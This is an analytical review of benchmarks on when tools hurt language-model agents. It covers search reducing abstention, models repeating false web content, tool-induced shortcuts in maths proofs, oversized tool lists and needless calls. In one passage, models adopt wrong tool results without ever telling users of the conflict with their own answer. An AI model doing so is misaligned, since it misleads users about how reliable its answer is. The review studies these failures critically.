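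Errors in calling a tool matter less when a model can't do the work itself. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that, on the harder problems of a test called PermutationProbe, twelve models scored 17–42% by reasoning alone and 76–94% with an exact solver. The remaining 6–24% of answers failed because of formatting, parsing and copying errors between the model and the tool. Losing up to a quarter of answers this way would badly lower scores on arithmetic that a model already solves, but here the loss was small compared with the gain.

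### A partial repair

If models answer wrongly because they stop before finishing the calculation, making them continue should help. With working tools, 58% of Qwen3-4B's errors on GSM8K and 70% of Qwen3-32B's came from runs with too few successful calculator steps to complete the solution. Zhang and colleagues built G-STEP, a small classifier that runs when the agent tries to give its final answer and either accepts the answer or prompts the agent to check its work and call the calculator again.

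The team trained the classifier on half of the problems, treating cases where the agent failed but plain reasoning succeeded as the main sign that the agent should continue. On the other half, G-STEP raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 50.6% to 69.1%. A version that also asked the model to reason in words before the next call reached 74.9%, closing about three quarters of the gap between the original 50.6% and the plain-reasoning score of 82.6%.

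The same version raised Qwen3-32B's score by 4.2 points and GPT-4.1-mini's by only 0.6. Zhang and colleagues attribute the Qwen3-32B result to that model's larger format loss, which extra calls can't undo. On HotpotQA, no version of the gate raised any model's score by more than 1.8 points.

The gain for Qwen3-4B shows that the model can make calls and still avoid much of its loss. The classifier's role in that gain is less clear. It triggers another step whenever it estimates at least a 5% chance that one is needed, so an agent that always checked its work once more might do equally well. On arithmetic, removing the calculator would still produce more correct answers than adding the gate for all three models.

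## When do a tool's results mislead the model?

A tool call can run as intended and still lower the score because of the text it returns. A search may find nothing relevant, or a page that is false or out of date. The result may contradict a correct answer the model would otherwise have given. Even a correct result can lower the score if the task requires an argument and the model reports the tool's output instead.

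### Questions that have no answer

A model asked "How many eggs do tigers lay?" should point out that tigers don't lay eggs. A model abstains when it declines to give a direct answer, either by correcting the question, as here, or by asking for details or admitting that it doesn't know. Search can make a model less likely to abstain, because a search engine nearly always returns something and some of it may look like an answer.

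*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions are about things nobody knows yet, such as the winner of the 2030 World Cup. Others rest on a false premise, like the tiger question, or leave out a necessary detail, such as whether "the capital of Georgia" refers to the country or the American state. The researchers matched these with answerable questions of similar length and subject. Nine models answered first without search, then with up to ten searches of a 2025 copy of Wikipedia.

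Search raised the average score on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the rate of correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Xie and colleagues report these as relative changes, a 24.0% gain and a 12.8% loss.

Most of the drop in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose score fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models lost 2.5 points on average, and one of them, Kimi-K2, gained half a point. The published average also seems slightly off, since the nine models' individual scores without search average 53.6%, which would make the average loss 5.9 points.

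### How the mix of questions decides the total

If u is the share of unanswerable questions, search changes the overall score by 13.3(1 − u) − 7.0u points. The table uses the published averages to calculate this change for three hypothetical values of u.

| Unanswerable questions | Correct responses without search | Correct responses with search | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.4% | 66.7% | +11.3 |
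| 50% | 55.1% | 58.3% | +3.2 |
| 90% | 54.8% | 49.8% | −5.0 |

The total turns negative when about two thirds of the questions are unanswerable, or about 84% if Hermes3-3B is excluded. The share of unanswerable questions that a general assistant receives is probably far below either threshold, so search would usually raise its total.

That calculation weights all mistakes equally. In medicine or law, an invented answer may do more damage than a missing one. If half the questions are unanswerable, search does more harm than good once a failure to abstain counts about 1.9 times as much as a wrong answer to an answerable question. If 10% are unanswerable, it would have to count 17 times as much.

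### Which text does the damage

Xie and colleagues also gave six of the models, not including Hermes3-3B, four different sources to search. The table gives the average scores.

| Source | Correct answers | Correct abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 59.8% | 52.5% |
| Wikipedia, 2025 | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Wikipedia, 2018 | 71.1% | 47.9% |
| Noisy web text without Wikipedia | 70.1% | 50.1% |
| Live web search | 72.3% | 46.5% |

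The noisy text lowered abstention no more than current Wikipedia did. It mainly made the models search more, which raised the cost of each correct response to 3.6 times the Wikipedia figure. Live web search produced the most correct answers and the fewest correct abstentions. For these six models, the threshold with live search is about 68% unanswerable questions.

Text that seems to answer the question may do more harm than text that is plainly irrelevant. The models correctly abstained on only 16–20% of unanswerable questions when every retrieved document appeared to support an answer, compared with 89–99% when every document suggested that the question had no answer. The documents may not have caused this difference, because questions that retrieve documents suggesting no answer may also be easier to recognise as unanswerable. Adding ten artificial documents of this kind for each question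 raised abstention by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search tool ranked them too low for the models to see.

Adding examples of good abstention to the prompt had a larger effect. It raised the abstention score from 50.2% to 63.4% but lowered the answer score from 71.4% to 69.6%. Both scores were still higher than the models' scores without search. But the models did not get these examples when tested without search, so search may still lower abstention under the improved prompt.

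### Conflicting and unhelpful search results

Search can also mislead a model on questions that have an answer. The Seal-Hard set in *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 254 factual questions for which a web search returns either conflicting answers or no correct answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | Without search | With search | Source of the search results |
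|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 63.8 | Built-in search |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.9 | 60.2 | Built-in search |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 20.5 | Built-in search |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.8 | 11.8 | Built-in search |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.3 | 11.4 | Inserted into the prompt |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4 | 11.0 | Inserted into the prompt |

When researchers ran searches and put the results in DeepSeek-R1's prompt, its score on questions whose answers never change fell from 32.9% to 15.2%. Its score on questions about events in 2025 rose from 0% to 5.4%. The model made no tool calls itself, so the calling procedure can't explain the loss. The pattern is consistent with the search results displacing knowledge the model already had and supplying a little that it lacked.

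The size of the loss is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Pham and colleagues report that the same model scored 19.3% without search and 15.4% with it, but with 254 questions that difference could be due to chance. GPT-4.1-mini's drop amounts to five questions. GPT-4.1 scored 5.5 points higher with built-in search than without search, but slightly lower, at 14.6%, when results were inserted into its prompt. Letting a model choose its own queries may prevent some of the loss, but the two methods also supply different pages, which could explain the difference.

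Good search results would not have been enough. When DeepSeek-R1 received only pages that supported the right answer, it still scored just 49.2%.

The large gains for the GPT-5 models also need some caution, because Pham and colleagues tested these models after publishing the questions online and could not prevent them from finding the dataset. On Seal-0, the hardest 111 questions, GPT-5 scored 15.3% without search and 43.2% with it. Seal-0 was especially unfavourable to search by older models, because the team kept only questions that several of them, including GPT-4.1, had repeatedly failed both with and without browsing.

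Newer models score higher on Seal-0. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) lists scores with search of 61.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 51.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 42.3% for GPT-5.2. The DeepSeek run blocked pages known to hold benchmark answers, while the other three scores come from earlier reports with their own settings. With 111 questions, each score has a standard error of nearly 5 points. There are no matching scores without search, so these figures can't show how often search still turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

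### False content from the web

*The Web Tool Trap* (Guo, Nie and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as browsing agents on 1,500 queries about subjects such as medicine and finance. It measured how much of the false content each model retrieved ended up in its answer. The share was lowest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 28.0%, and highest for Llama 3.1 70B, at 67.7%. For GPT-4o it was 37.9%.

On this measure, a model that ignored everything it found would get a perfect score of zero, even if most of the pages were accurate. Guo and colleagues also don't compare accuracy with and without search, so their figures show that models trust what they find too readily, but not that search lowered the models' scores.

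They tested three remedies on one model, Qwen2.5-72B:

- Training on pairs of responses with and without tools, which penalised search when both gave the same answer, reduced unnecessary searches from 47.3% by 7.2 points.
- Changing the model's attention weights to favour content that matched the search keywords reduced the adoption of false content from 58.7% by 12.4 points.
- Splitting a complex query into smaller ones that depend on each other brought the agent's search plans closer to those of experts.

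All three together reduced the adoption of false content by 14.1 points, which still left it at about 45%. Matching keywords removes irrelevant text, but a false page can match every keyword. To show that the model judged sources better, the researchers would also have to check that it still used true content as often as before.

### Which source models follow

When a tool's result contradicts the answer a model would have given alone, the model should follow whichever is correct. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this. The researchers asked five open models 542 factual questions without a tool, then repeated each question with a tool result that they had made either right or wrong. The table shows what the four models trained to follow instructions did, in percent.

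| Model | Kept its correct answer when the tool was wrong | Followed the tool when only the tool was right | Repeated the tool's answer when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1 | 93.1 | 78.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2 | 86.3 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.5 | 91.8 | 86.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.9 | 86.0 | 78.4 |

These models follow the tool almost regardless of whether it is right. Two annotators read 120 responses that had adopted a wrong result and found none that told the user it conflicted with the model's own answer. Size helped only a little, since a 70-billion-parameter Llama kept its correct answer 21% of the time. Varlamov and colleagues tested no commercial models.

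The ToolGate agents gave up a correct answer after only 13.9% of wrong results. They could look at the image again, whereas the models in MemToC could check a result only against memory. This may explain much of the difference, although the models were also different.

Whether a model follows a wrong value can also depend on how the value is presented. When Varlamov and colleagues presented the same wrong value as a retrieved passage instead of a tool result, Qwen2.5 7B followed it 35 points less often and Llama 3.1 8B 11 points less often. The other three models showed no clear change.

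### When following the tool is right

Following the tool can still be a good policy. Llama 3.1 8B knew the answer to only about 30% of the questions. Suppose a model answers a share m of questions correctly by itself, the tool is right on a share r, and their errors are independent. If the model is always right when both sources are right, its score with the tool at Llama's rates is:

m·r + 0.171·m·(1 − r) + 0.931·(1 − m)·r

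For m = 30%, the score with the tool is higher than m whenever the tool is right more than about 28% of the time. For m = 90%, the tool has to be right more than about 89% of the time. The same tendency to accept a tool's results therefore raises a weak model's score with a mediocre tool but lowers a strong model's score with that tool.

*When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) gives an example where following the tool helped. The agents sorted research papers into 40 subject areas using a graph neural network, a separate model that predicts a paper's subject from its text and citations. An agent built on Qwen2.5 7B gave the same answer as the network on 97.6% to 99.2% of papers. The agent's accuracy was 16% to 42% without the tool, depending on the group of papers, and 29% to 71% with it.

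The agent could have been more selective, because the tool also offered a score warning when the network was likely to be wrong about a paper. In 83% of cases, though, the agent made a single call and never looked at the score. For papers that mostly cite others on the same subject, a separate agent that looked up the subjects of neighbouring papers was right 81% of the time, compared with 71% for the agent with the network. No agent had both tools, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent would have ignored the better one. The prompt also told the agents to consult their tools before answering.

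Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, studied conflicts that arise with ordinary tool use. They gave each model mathematics, science and general knowledge tests, telling it to answer from memory alone and then with tools alone. The table gives percentages of all questions.

| Model | Answers differ | Only the tool-based answer is right | Only the memory-based answer is right | Both are wrong |
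|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1 | 7.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 9.1 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 26.9 | 8.3 | 11.6 | 7.0 |
| QwQ 32B | 75.4 | 5.6 | 33.4 | 36.4 |

When the tool-based answer conflicts with the one from memory, GPT-4o would do better to follow the tool-based answer, and QwQ would do better to follow its memory. But the tool-based answer is the model's final answer, so QwQ's may be wrong because the model made bad calls or misread good results. Some of the disagreements are also due to chance.

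Given both answers, GPT-4o chose the wrong one in about 42% of conflicts, whichever source was right, which is only slightly better than chance. That figure is a share of conflicts under Cheng and colleagues' formal definitions, but their discussion treats the same figures as shares of all responses. They also report an average conflict rate of 49.8%, although the rates they list for the seven models average 39.9%. Because of these inconsistencies, the results are better evidence that the right source varies between models than of how often models choose it.

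### Making models more sceptical

In MemToC, warning Llama 3.1 8B that the tool might be unreliable made it keep its correct answer 13 percentage points more often but follow a correct tool 7 points less often. Asking the model to decide which source was more likely to be right raised the first rate by 32 points and lowered the second by 9. If these effects hold at other levels of accuracy, the second prompt helps a model that is right 30% of the time only when the tool's accuracy is below about 60%. For a model that is right 90% of the time, that limit rises to about 97%.

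As a serious side effect, both prompts made Llama abstain less often when the tool returned an error message instead of an answer, by 61 points with the warning and 54 points with the second prompt.

Training on examples of correct choices worked well for some models. Gemma 2 9B then kept its correct answers 17.0 points more often and followed correct tool results 5.6 points more often. The same training made Mistral 7B less likely to follow tool results in general. It kept its correct answers 41.8 points more often but followed correct tool results 27.6 points less often.

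### A correct result that replaces reasoning

Suppose a problem asks for the smallest value of an expression. A model with a code interpreter can try thousands of inputs and report the smallest value it finds. That value may be right, but the model hasn't shown that no smaller one exists. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) calls this tool-induced myopia, meaning that access to a tool narrows the model's reasoning to what the tool can compute.

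They gave seven commercial models 1,000 competition problems on which Python helps but does not provide a full solution by itself. They scored the results in four ways:

- **Final-answer accuracy** is the share of problems with the correct final answer.
- **Win rate** is the share of comparisons in which GPT-5, acting as judge, finds fewer errors in one written solution than in the other.
- **Miss rate** is the share of steps in a reference solution that are missing from the model's solution.
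- **Step score** is the rating that a small model trained to check mathematical steps gives to a solution.

The last three use only problems that the model answered correctly. The arrows in the table run from the no-tool condition to the tool-available condition.

| Model | Final-answer accuracy | Win rate, without / with tool | Miss rate | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 56.0 / 44.0 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 57.5 → 50.2 |
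| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 49.0 / 50.9 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 73.6 → 67.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 41.3 / 58.6 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 77.9 → 57.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 58.6 / 41.4 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 93.0 → 88.9 |
| Average of all seven | 37.8 → 43.3 | 52.4 / 47.6 | 46.2 → 48.8 | 76.7 → 71.1 |

On average, the interpreter raised accuracy, but all three measures of written reasoning got worse. This pattern is weaker in the models whose accuracy rose most. Accuracy rose most for o4-mini, by 19.3 points, and the judge slightly preferred its solutions with the tool. The judge clearly preferred Claude Opus 4's solutions with the tool.

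Scoring the reasoning only on correct answers also creates a selection problem, because a model with the interpreter solves extra problems that may be harder to explain. Suppose o4-mini still solved the 451 problems it had solved without the interpreter and explained them just as well. If it missed 52.5% of the reference steps on the 193 extra problems, its average miss rate would be 47.6%, which is the reported figure. Selection explains GPT-5's result less easily. If GPT-5 still solved its 675 problems, explained them just as well, and missed every step on the 44 extra ones, its miss rate would rise only to 42.5%, below the reported 43.8%.

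The reasoning scores have other weaknesses. The miss rate can penalise a valid solution that takes a different route from the reference. The step checker scores GPT-4.1-mini far higher than GPT-5, which suggests that the checker handles long solutions badly. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues read the ten most suspicious solutions from each model and found tool-induced myopia in 54.3% of them, so nearly half of even these were false alarms.

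### The chosen score decides whether the tool hurt

Final-answer accuracy suits an engineer who needs only the number, and by that measure the interpreter helped six of the seven models. A teacher who wants a worked solution might instead give a wrong answer zero and a right answer the step checker's score. Under that rule, GPT-5 falls from 38.8 to 36.1 points out of 100 with the interpreter, even though it solves more problems. o4-mini rises from 33.2 to 43.7 because its extra correct answers outweigh the lower quality of its steps.

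The choice of score also affects whether a remedy seems to work. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues added a sentence to GPT-4.1's prompt telling it to treat code results only as hints and derive the solution by mathematical reasoning. The judge preferred the new solutions to the original tool-assisted ones in 52.7% of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. Training the model to prefer well-argued solutions raised that preference to 58.2% and lowered the miss rate from 49.9% to 46.6%, while accuracy barely changed, at 27.6%. Both remedies lowered the step score, from 85.9 to 82.9 with the prompt and 83.3 with the training.

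## Does a larger set of tools make the harm worse?

In the test by Paturi and colleagues, a single unneeded tool lowered some models' scores. Adding more tools often lowers scores further, but the number of tools doesn't reliably predict by how much. Some models complete every task with 100 tools available, while others make mistakes when choosing among five similar ones.

Each added tool can do harm in three ways. Its definition gives the model more text to read. The model may confuse it with the needed tool if the two are similar, as calc_area_triangle and calculate_triangle_area are. It also gives the model another action, which it may take at the wrong time, such as sending an email before reading the message it is answering.

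These effects aren't proportional to the number of tools. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a setup in which 58 tools take up about 55,000 tokens, with 21,000 of those tokens taken up by 11 tools for the messaging service Slack. The agents in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) had 29 simple tools that took up little more than 2,000 tokens. But a larger collection is more likely to contain tools that resemble each other, as *Chain-of-Tools* (2025) points out.

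Changing only the length of the tool list therefore usually changes all three at once. An experimenter could separate them by keeping the needed tool in every condition and adding something different in each: plain text of the same length, unrelated tools, near-duplicates of the needed tool, or tools that belong to a later step. The main experiments on set size do not include all of these conditions.

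### Shrinking the list around the needed tool

*Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues, 2025) turns questions about 11 databases into tasks for agents. In one version, each of 1,257 questions needs a single call to one specific tool, such as one that returns the zip codes in a school district. The agent sees all the tools for that database, 125 on average.

The team then cut each list to 75%, 50%, 25% and 10% of its length, always keeping the needed tool and choosing the rest at random. The full lists had 61 to 156 tools, and the shortest had 6 to 15. The agents chose the right tool more often as the list shrank. The best agent, built on GPT-4o, completed 50% of the tasks with the full list and 71% with the shortest.

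The questions stayed the same, so differences in difficulty can't explain the 21-point gain. But removing tools at random takes away text, similar options and wrong actions together, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from each. The gain is also a best case for shortening a list, because a real filter might remove the tool the question needs.

This agent still failed 29% of the tasks with the shortest lists, so list length explains less than half of its failures. Two other versions of the benchmark offer fewer tools but require an average of almost three calls per question. The GPT-4o agent completed 15% of the tasks in the version with 7 tools and 12% in the one with 49.

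### A hundred tools and five kinds of distractor

Suresh Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, built a more deliberate test. It has 102 tasks involving calendars, emails and files, and a registry of 100 invented tools. Apart from the tools that the tasks need, the registry contains:

- tools that fit the subject but not the task, such as one that creates a calendar event when the user wants to move one;
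- tools that become useful only later, such as one that updates an event before the agent has found the event's ID;
- near-duplicates, such as search_emails and search_email_ids;
- risky tools that send, share or delete something;
- tools from unrelated fields, such as payments and security.

Their own filter works forwards from what the agent already knows, using a record of what each tool requires and produces. Suppose a user asks to move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM. The tool that updates an event requires the event's ID, which a calendar search produces. The filter finds the shortest chain of tools that reaches the goal, here a search followed by an update, and shows the model only the search tool. Once the agent has the ID, the filter shows only the update tool.

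Suresh Babu and Iyer compared this filter with five other ways of choosing the visible tools. The table gives averages over four models, which had to pick exactly one visible tool at each step.

| Tools shown at each step | Average number | Tasks completed | Wrong calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100 | 83% | 1.25 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 10 | 72% | 1.93 |
| Every tool whose inputs are known | 5.7 | 65% | 1.98 |
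| Five best keyword matches | 5 | 61% | 2.36 |
| All tools on the shortest chain | 1.9 | 99% | 0.03 |
| Next tool on the shortest chain | 1 | 99% | 0.01 |

Three of the five shorter lists did worse than the full one. A keyword filter can drop the needed tool, which would explain two of these results. A missing tool can't explain the third, because that list included every tool whose inputs were known and so should always have contained the one needed next.

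The simulation may be responsible because its tools return stored replies. An agent that sees the full list may be able to skip a search, call a later tool directly and still reach the goal. One of the models, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, completed every task with all 100 tools while averaging 1.10 wrong calls per task, so a wrong call often didn't prevent the agent from completing the task.

The 99% in the last row also needs careful interpretation. The filter left the model only one tool, so the model only had to fill in the arguments. The filter could select the tool because the researchers had supplied the goal and an accurate description of each tool's inputs and outputs. The goal may be hard to specify this way for an open-ended request.

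With all 100 tools, the four models completed 83% of tasks on average, but their results differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova 2 Lite completed every task, so the long list did not lower their scores. Nova 2 Pro completed 83%. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 48%, compared with 94% when it saw one tool at a time.

### When tasks with more tools are harder

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. The agents can also call tools that do a job in one step, such as installing an extension in a code editor. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy dropped sharply on the tasks with the most tools available.

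The agent's accuracy without any tools fell as well, so this drop is weak evidence that more tools do more harm. An "available" tool here is one that would make the task more efficient, so tasks with many of them tend to be long and complicated. Tools still helped on these tasks. When a task called for four rounds of tool use, Sonnet 4 scored 16.7% with tools and 0% by clicking and typing alone.

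A separate test used the same tasks but changed the list of tools given to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Normally, the harness provided only the tools for the application in use, in alphabetical order.

| Tools shown to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
| Tools for the current application | 20.5% |
| The same tools in random order | 22.7% |
| All 158 tools | 15.5% |

Showing all 158 tools lowered the score by 5 points, but the score was still twice as high as without tools. By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error of a difference on these 361 tasks is about 2 points, so the drop is probably real, but the gain from shuffling could be due to chance.

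Jia and colleagues suggest that the long list made the model less likely to use tools. On the 250 tasks where a tool could help, the model completed 12.4% with a tool, down from 20.4%, and 5.6% without one, up from 4.5%. These figures fit that explanation, but they would look much the same if the model had called tools just as often and picked the wrong ones.

In *InfoMosaic-Bench* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), agents chose wrong tools more often in the fields with the largest toolsets. But each field also had its own questions, so this result too could reflect the tasks rather than the number of tools. The table gives a fairer comparison, showing how GPT-5 did on the same questions when it had a field's specialised tools instead of a web search.

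| Questions | Specialised tools | Web search only | Specialised tools instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 11 | 36% | 46% |
| Medicine and biology | 15 | 53% | 43% |
| Maps | 20 | 33% | 40% |
| Finance | 29 | 41% | 30% |
| Several fields at once | 77 | 42% | 40% |

The number of tools doesn't predict how the score changes. GPT-5's score rose with 20 map tools, fell with 15 medical ones, and barely changed with all 77 tools. Each of these changes is uncertain by roughly 5 points, because each field has about 100 questions.

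### Tool-space interference

Tools from different developers can also interfere with each other. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* defines tool-space interference as cases where tools or agents that are reasonable separately make the whole system less effective when they are present together. This definition covers extra steps and higher costs as well as failed tasks, so it is broader than a lower score.

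Microsoft researchers collected 1,470 working MCP servers, the programs that supply tools through MCP, from two public catalogues. Most servers offered four tools or fewer, but the largest offered 256. The researchers found 775 tools with clashing names, and 32 servers had a tool called "search". Of the 1,312 tools they called successfully, most returned 98 tokens or fewer, but one returned an average of 557,766, more than fits in GPT-5's context window.

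These figures describe the available tools, not how often those tools cause an agent to fail. A name clash matters only when an agent connects to both servers, and some programs, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, avoid it by adding a prefix to each name.

The claim that such tools interfere with each other rests on a hypothetical example. Microsoft imagines adding a set of tools for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to a team of agents that already has a web browser and a command line. The team then has three ways to do the same job, and they can become inconsistent. For instance, if one agent switches to another version of the code in the browser, the command line stays on the old one. This is plausible, but Microsoft reports no test of the team with and without the extra tools. It also states, citing other work, that large toolsets can lower performance by up to 85%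 for some models.

### Filters that miss the needed tool

The obvious remedy is to show the model only the relevant tools, but this can fail in a new way if the filter leaves out the one that the model needs. For a task that needs one tool:

success with a filter = chance that the list contains the needed tool × chance that the model succeeds when it does

*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) measured both parts with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A keyword search ranked 370 functions for each of 120 requests, and the model had to choose one from the top of the ranking. In the middle row of the table, a small trained program decided how many functions to show the model for each request.

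| Tools shown | Needed tool in the list | Right choice when it was there | Right choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

The longest list produced the most right choices overall, though only by about two requests. Repantis and colleagues emphasise that the model chose better from shorter lists, but those lists sometimes lacked the needed tool. With five tools, the search left out the needed one on 19 requests, and Sonnet 4.6 picked the wrong one on 13 of the other 101, so missing tools caused more failures than wrong choices did.

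The third column also compares different requests, because a short list contains the needed tool mainly when the request is easy. For 78 requests, the search ranked the needed tool first, so every list contained it. On those, the model was always right with one tool, because it could not choose wrongly. With five tools, it got four wrong, for an accuracy of 94.9%. On the 23 requests where the needed tool ranked between second and fifth, it was right only 60.9% of the time with five tools. The variable list did worse on these overall, at about 48%, because it often ended before the needed tool.

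A search misses the needed tool more often when the tools are harder to tell apart. In a test with 50 candidates per request, drawn from a collection of 3,251 tools, the needed tool was missing from the top five results 35% of the time and from the top twenty 23% of the time. The search method also matters. On another benchmark, a keyword search ranked the right tool first for 33% of requests, while a search that compared meanings did so for 60%.

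The formula also shows how often a filter must keep the needed tool to match the full list's success rate. The GPT-4o agent in *Live API-Bench* completed 50% of its tasks with the full list and 71% with a short list that always contained the needed tool. If every miss causes a failure and misses are equally common on all kinds of task, the filter must keep the needed tool at least about 70% of the time (50/71). For Claude Sonnet 4 in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, which completed every task with all 100 tools, a filter could only lower the success rate. Tasks with several steps need a more accurate filter. If misses are independent, a filter that keeps the needed tool 90% of the time at each step keeps it through three steps only 73% of the time.

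### Loading definitions on demand

A harness can let the model search for tools as it works, instead of filtering the list in advance. In Anthropic's version, the model starts with a search tool, whose definition takes about 500 tokens, plus any tools the developer keeps loaded. To do something on GitHub, for example, the model searches for "github", and the harness adds the few matching definitions to the context.

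In Anthropic's internal tests with large toolsets, letting the model search for tools instead of loading every definition raised Claude Opus 4's score from 49% to 74% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. Opus 4.5 scored higher with every definition loaded than Opus 4 did with search. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or tools behind these figures, so their uncertainty is unknown. It warns that search helps less when there are fewer than ten tools, when the definitions are short, or when the agent uses all the tools in every session.

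OpenAI found that tool search brought no gain in accuracy with GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026. Its version keeps a brief list of the tools in the context and fetches full definitions only when the model needs them, according to *GPT-5.4 deep dive* on the company's forum. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI tested this on 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers connected. Accuracy was the same as with every definition loaded, and the model used 47% fewer tokens. Either the full list did GPT-5.4 no harm, or the search missed enough tools to cancel the benefit. The two companies used different tasks and toolsets, so their results don't show which company's models handle long lists better.

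A small test on another 2026 model also found little harm from extra tools. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) gave GPT-5.3-Codex 25 tasks about faults in running software, with access to system logs, a team chat and a project planner. The model solved 8 tasks with all three tools and 9 without the chat and planner, but noticeably fewer without the logs. A one-task difference is too small to be meaningful, and a test with only 25 tasks could have missed even a loss of 15 percentage points.

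### Why a limit of 20 tools has little support

The experiments give no reason to treat OpenAI's soft limit of fewer than 20 tools as a threshold. Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task with a list of 100 tools, while Sonnet 4.6, a later model, chose wrongly on 9 of the 23 harder requests with lists of only five. The 11 Slack tools, though under the limit, take up ten times as much text as the 29 simple ones, which exceed it.

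Anthropic uses a different threshold, recommending that developers load tools on demand once they have about ten, or once the definitions exceed 10,000 tokens, while keeping the three to five most-used tools loaded. Anthropic knows its own models, but it published no accuracy figures for different numbers of tools to support these practical rules.

*The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) makes a more general argument and reports that accuracy falls by 10 to 16 points when a model sees 100 items instead of 10. Its framework comes from document retrieval, so the figure may not carry over to tools. Extra documents add text and can resemble the right one, but unlike extra tools, they don't give the model new actions to take.

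A developer can test how many tools a particular agent can handle by running the same tasks with increasingly long tool lists. Every list should include the tools the tasks need, and the added tools should come from the set the agent will actually have, including any near-duplicates. Running the tasks again with the real filter then shows how much of the gain from a shorter list remains when the filter sometimes leaves out a needed tool.

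## Why do models call tools they do not need?

Shortening a model's tool list does not prevent unnecessary calls, because the model can still call the one remaining tool for a sum it could do itself. Researchers have proposed three causes for these calls. Models may misjudge what they can do alone, training may give them no reason to avoid extra calls, and they may call a tool because the request fits the tool's arguments.

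### How often it happens

In February 2025, Qian and colleagues reported that on more than half of the GSM8K arithmetic problems, Llama 3.1 8B called a tool even though it could find the answer unaided. They also gave 50 problems that need no tool to XAgent and AgentGPT, two agent systems built on GPT models, and told them to use tools only when necessary. XAgent used tools 44 times, mostly to save results to files unnecessarily. AgentGPT wrote code 16 times, in at least one case after it had already produced the answer. The two systems took about ten times as long as a GPT model alone.

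More recent models can behave the same way. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a benchmark that mixes tasks most models can do without tools with tasks almost none can. The easy tasks include naming the capital of France and adding 20 and 20. With no instruction about when to use tools, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks, and Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482, about two per task.

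*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) found almost no unnecessary calls in most models. The test includes 250 control tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. A model should answer these directly, even though it has nine tools for the field. Of 19 models, 17 made a call on at most 1.6% of these tasks. The exceptions were Llama 3.1 70B, at 77.7%, and Llama 3.1 8B, at 98.4%.

Two differences between the tests may explain the contrast. Soni's system prompt told the models when to call a tool and when to answer directly. Soni's tools also look up specific facts, such as share prices and court rulings, whereas an easy When2Tool task is a small version of the job its tool does. The low rates may also partly reflect a general reluctance to call tools, because the same 17 models made no valid call on 12% to 29% of the tasks that required one.

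### Do models misjudge what they can do?

Models seem to call tools largely regardless of whether they need them. Zeng and colleagues found that models made almost as many calls on GSM8K problems they usually solved alone as on those they usually failed. The six large commercial models averaged 0.53 calls on the first group and 0.58 on the second, while the six general-purpose open models averaged 0.86 and 0.93.

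When the problems were sorted more finely, by success rate over 1,024 no-tool runs each, the number of calls still did not fall consistently as that rate rose. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved more than 90% of the time without tools, yet often made none on problems it solved less than 20% of the time. The exact numbers depend on the set-up, since the same model averaged only 0.56 calls on easy problems in the main comparison.

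Zeng and colleagues conclude that models have a false picture of their own knowledge, which they call a knowledge epistemic illusion. But flat call rates do not establish this, as their own formula for a rational decision shows. An ideal agent makes a call only if:

chance of a correct answer with the tool − chance without it > (λ / R) × extra cost of the call

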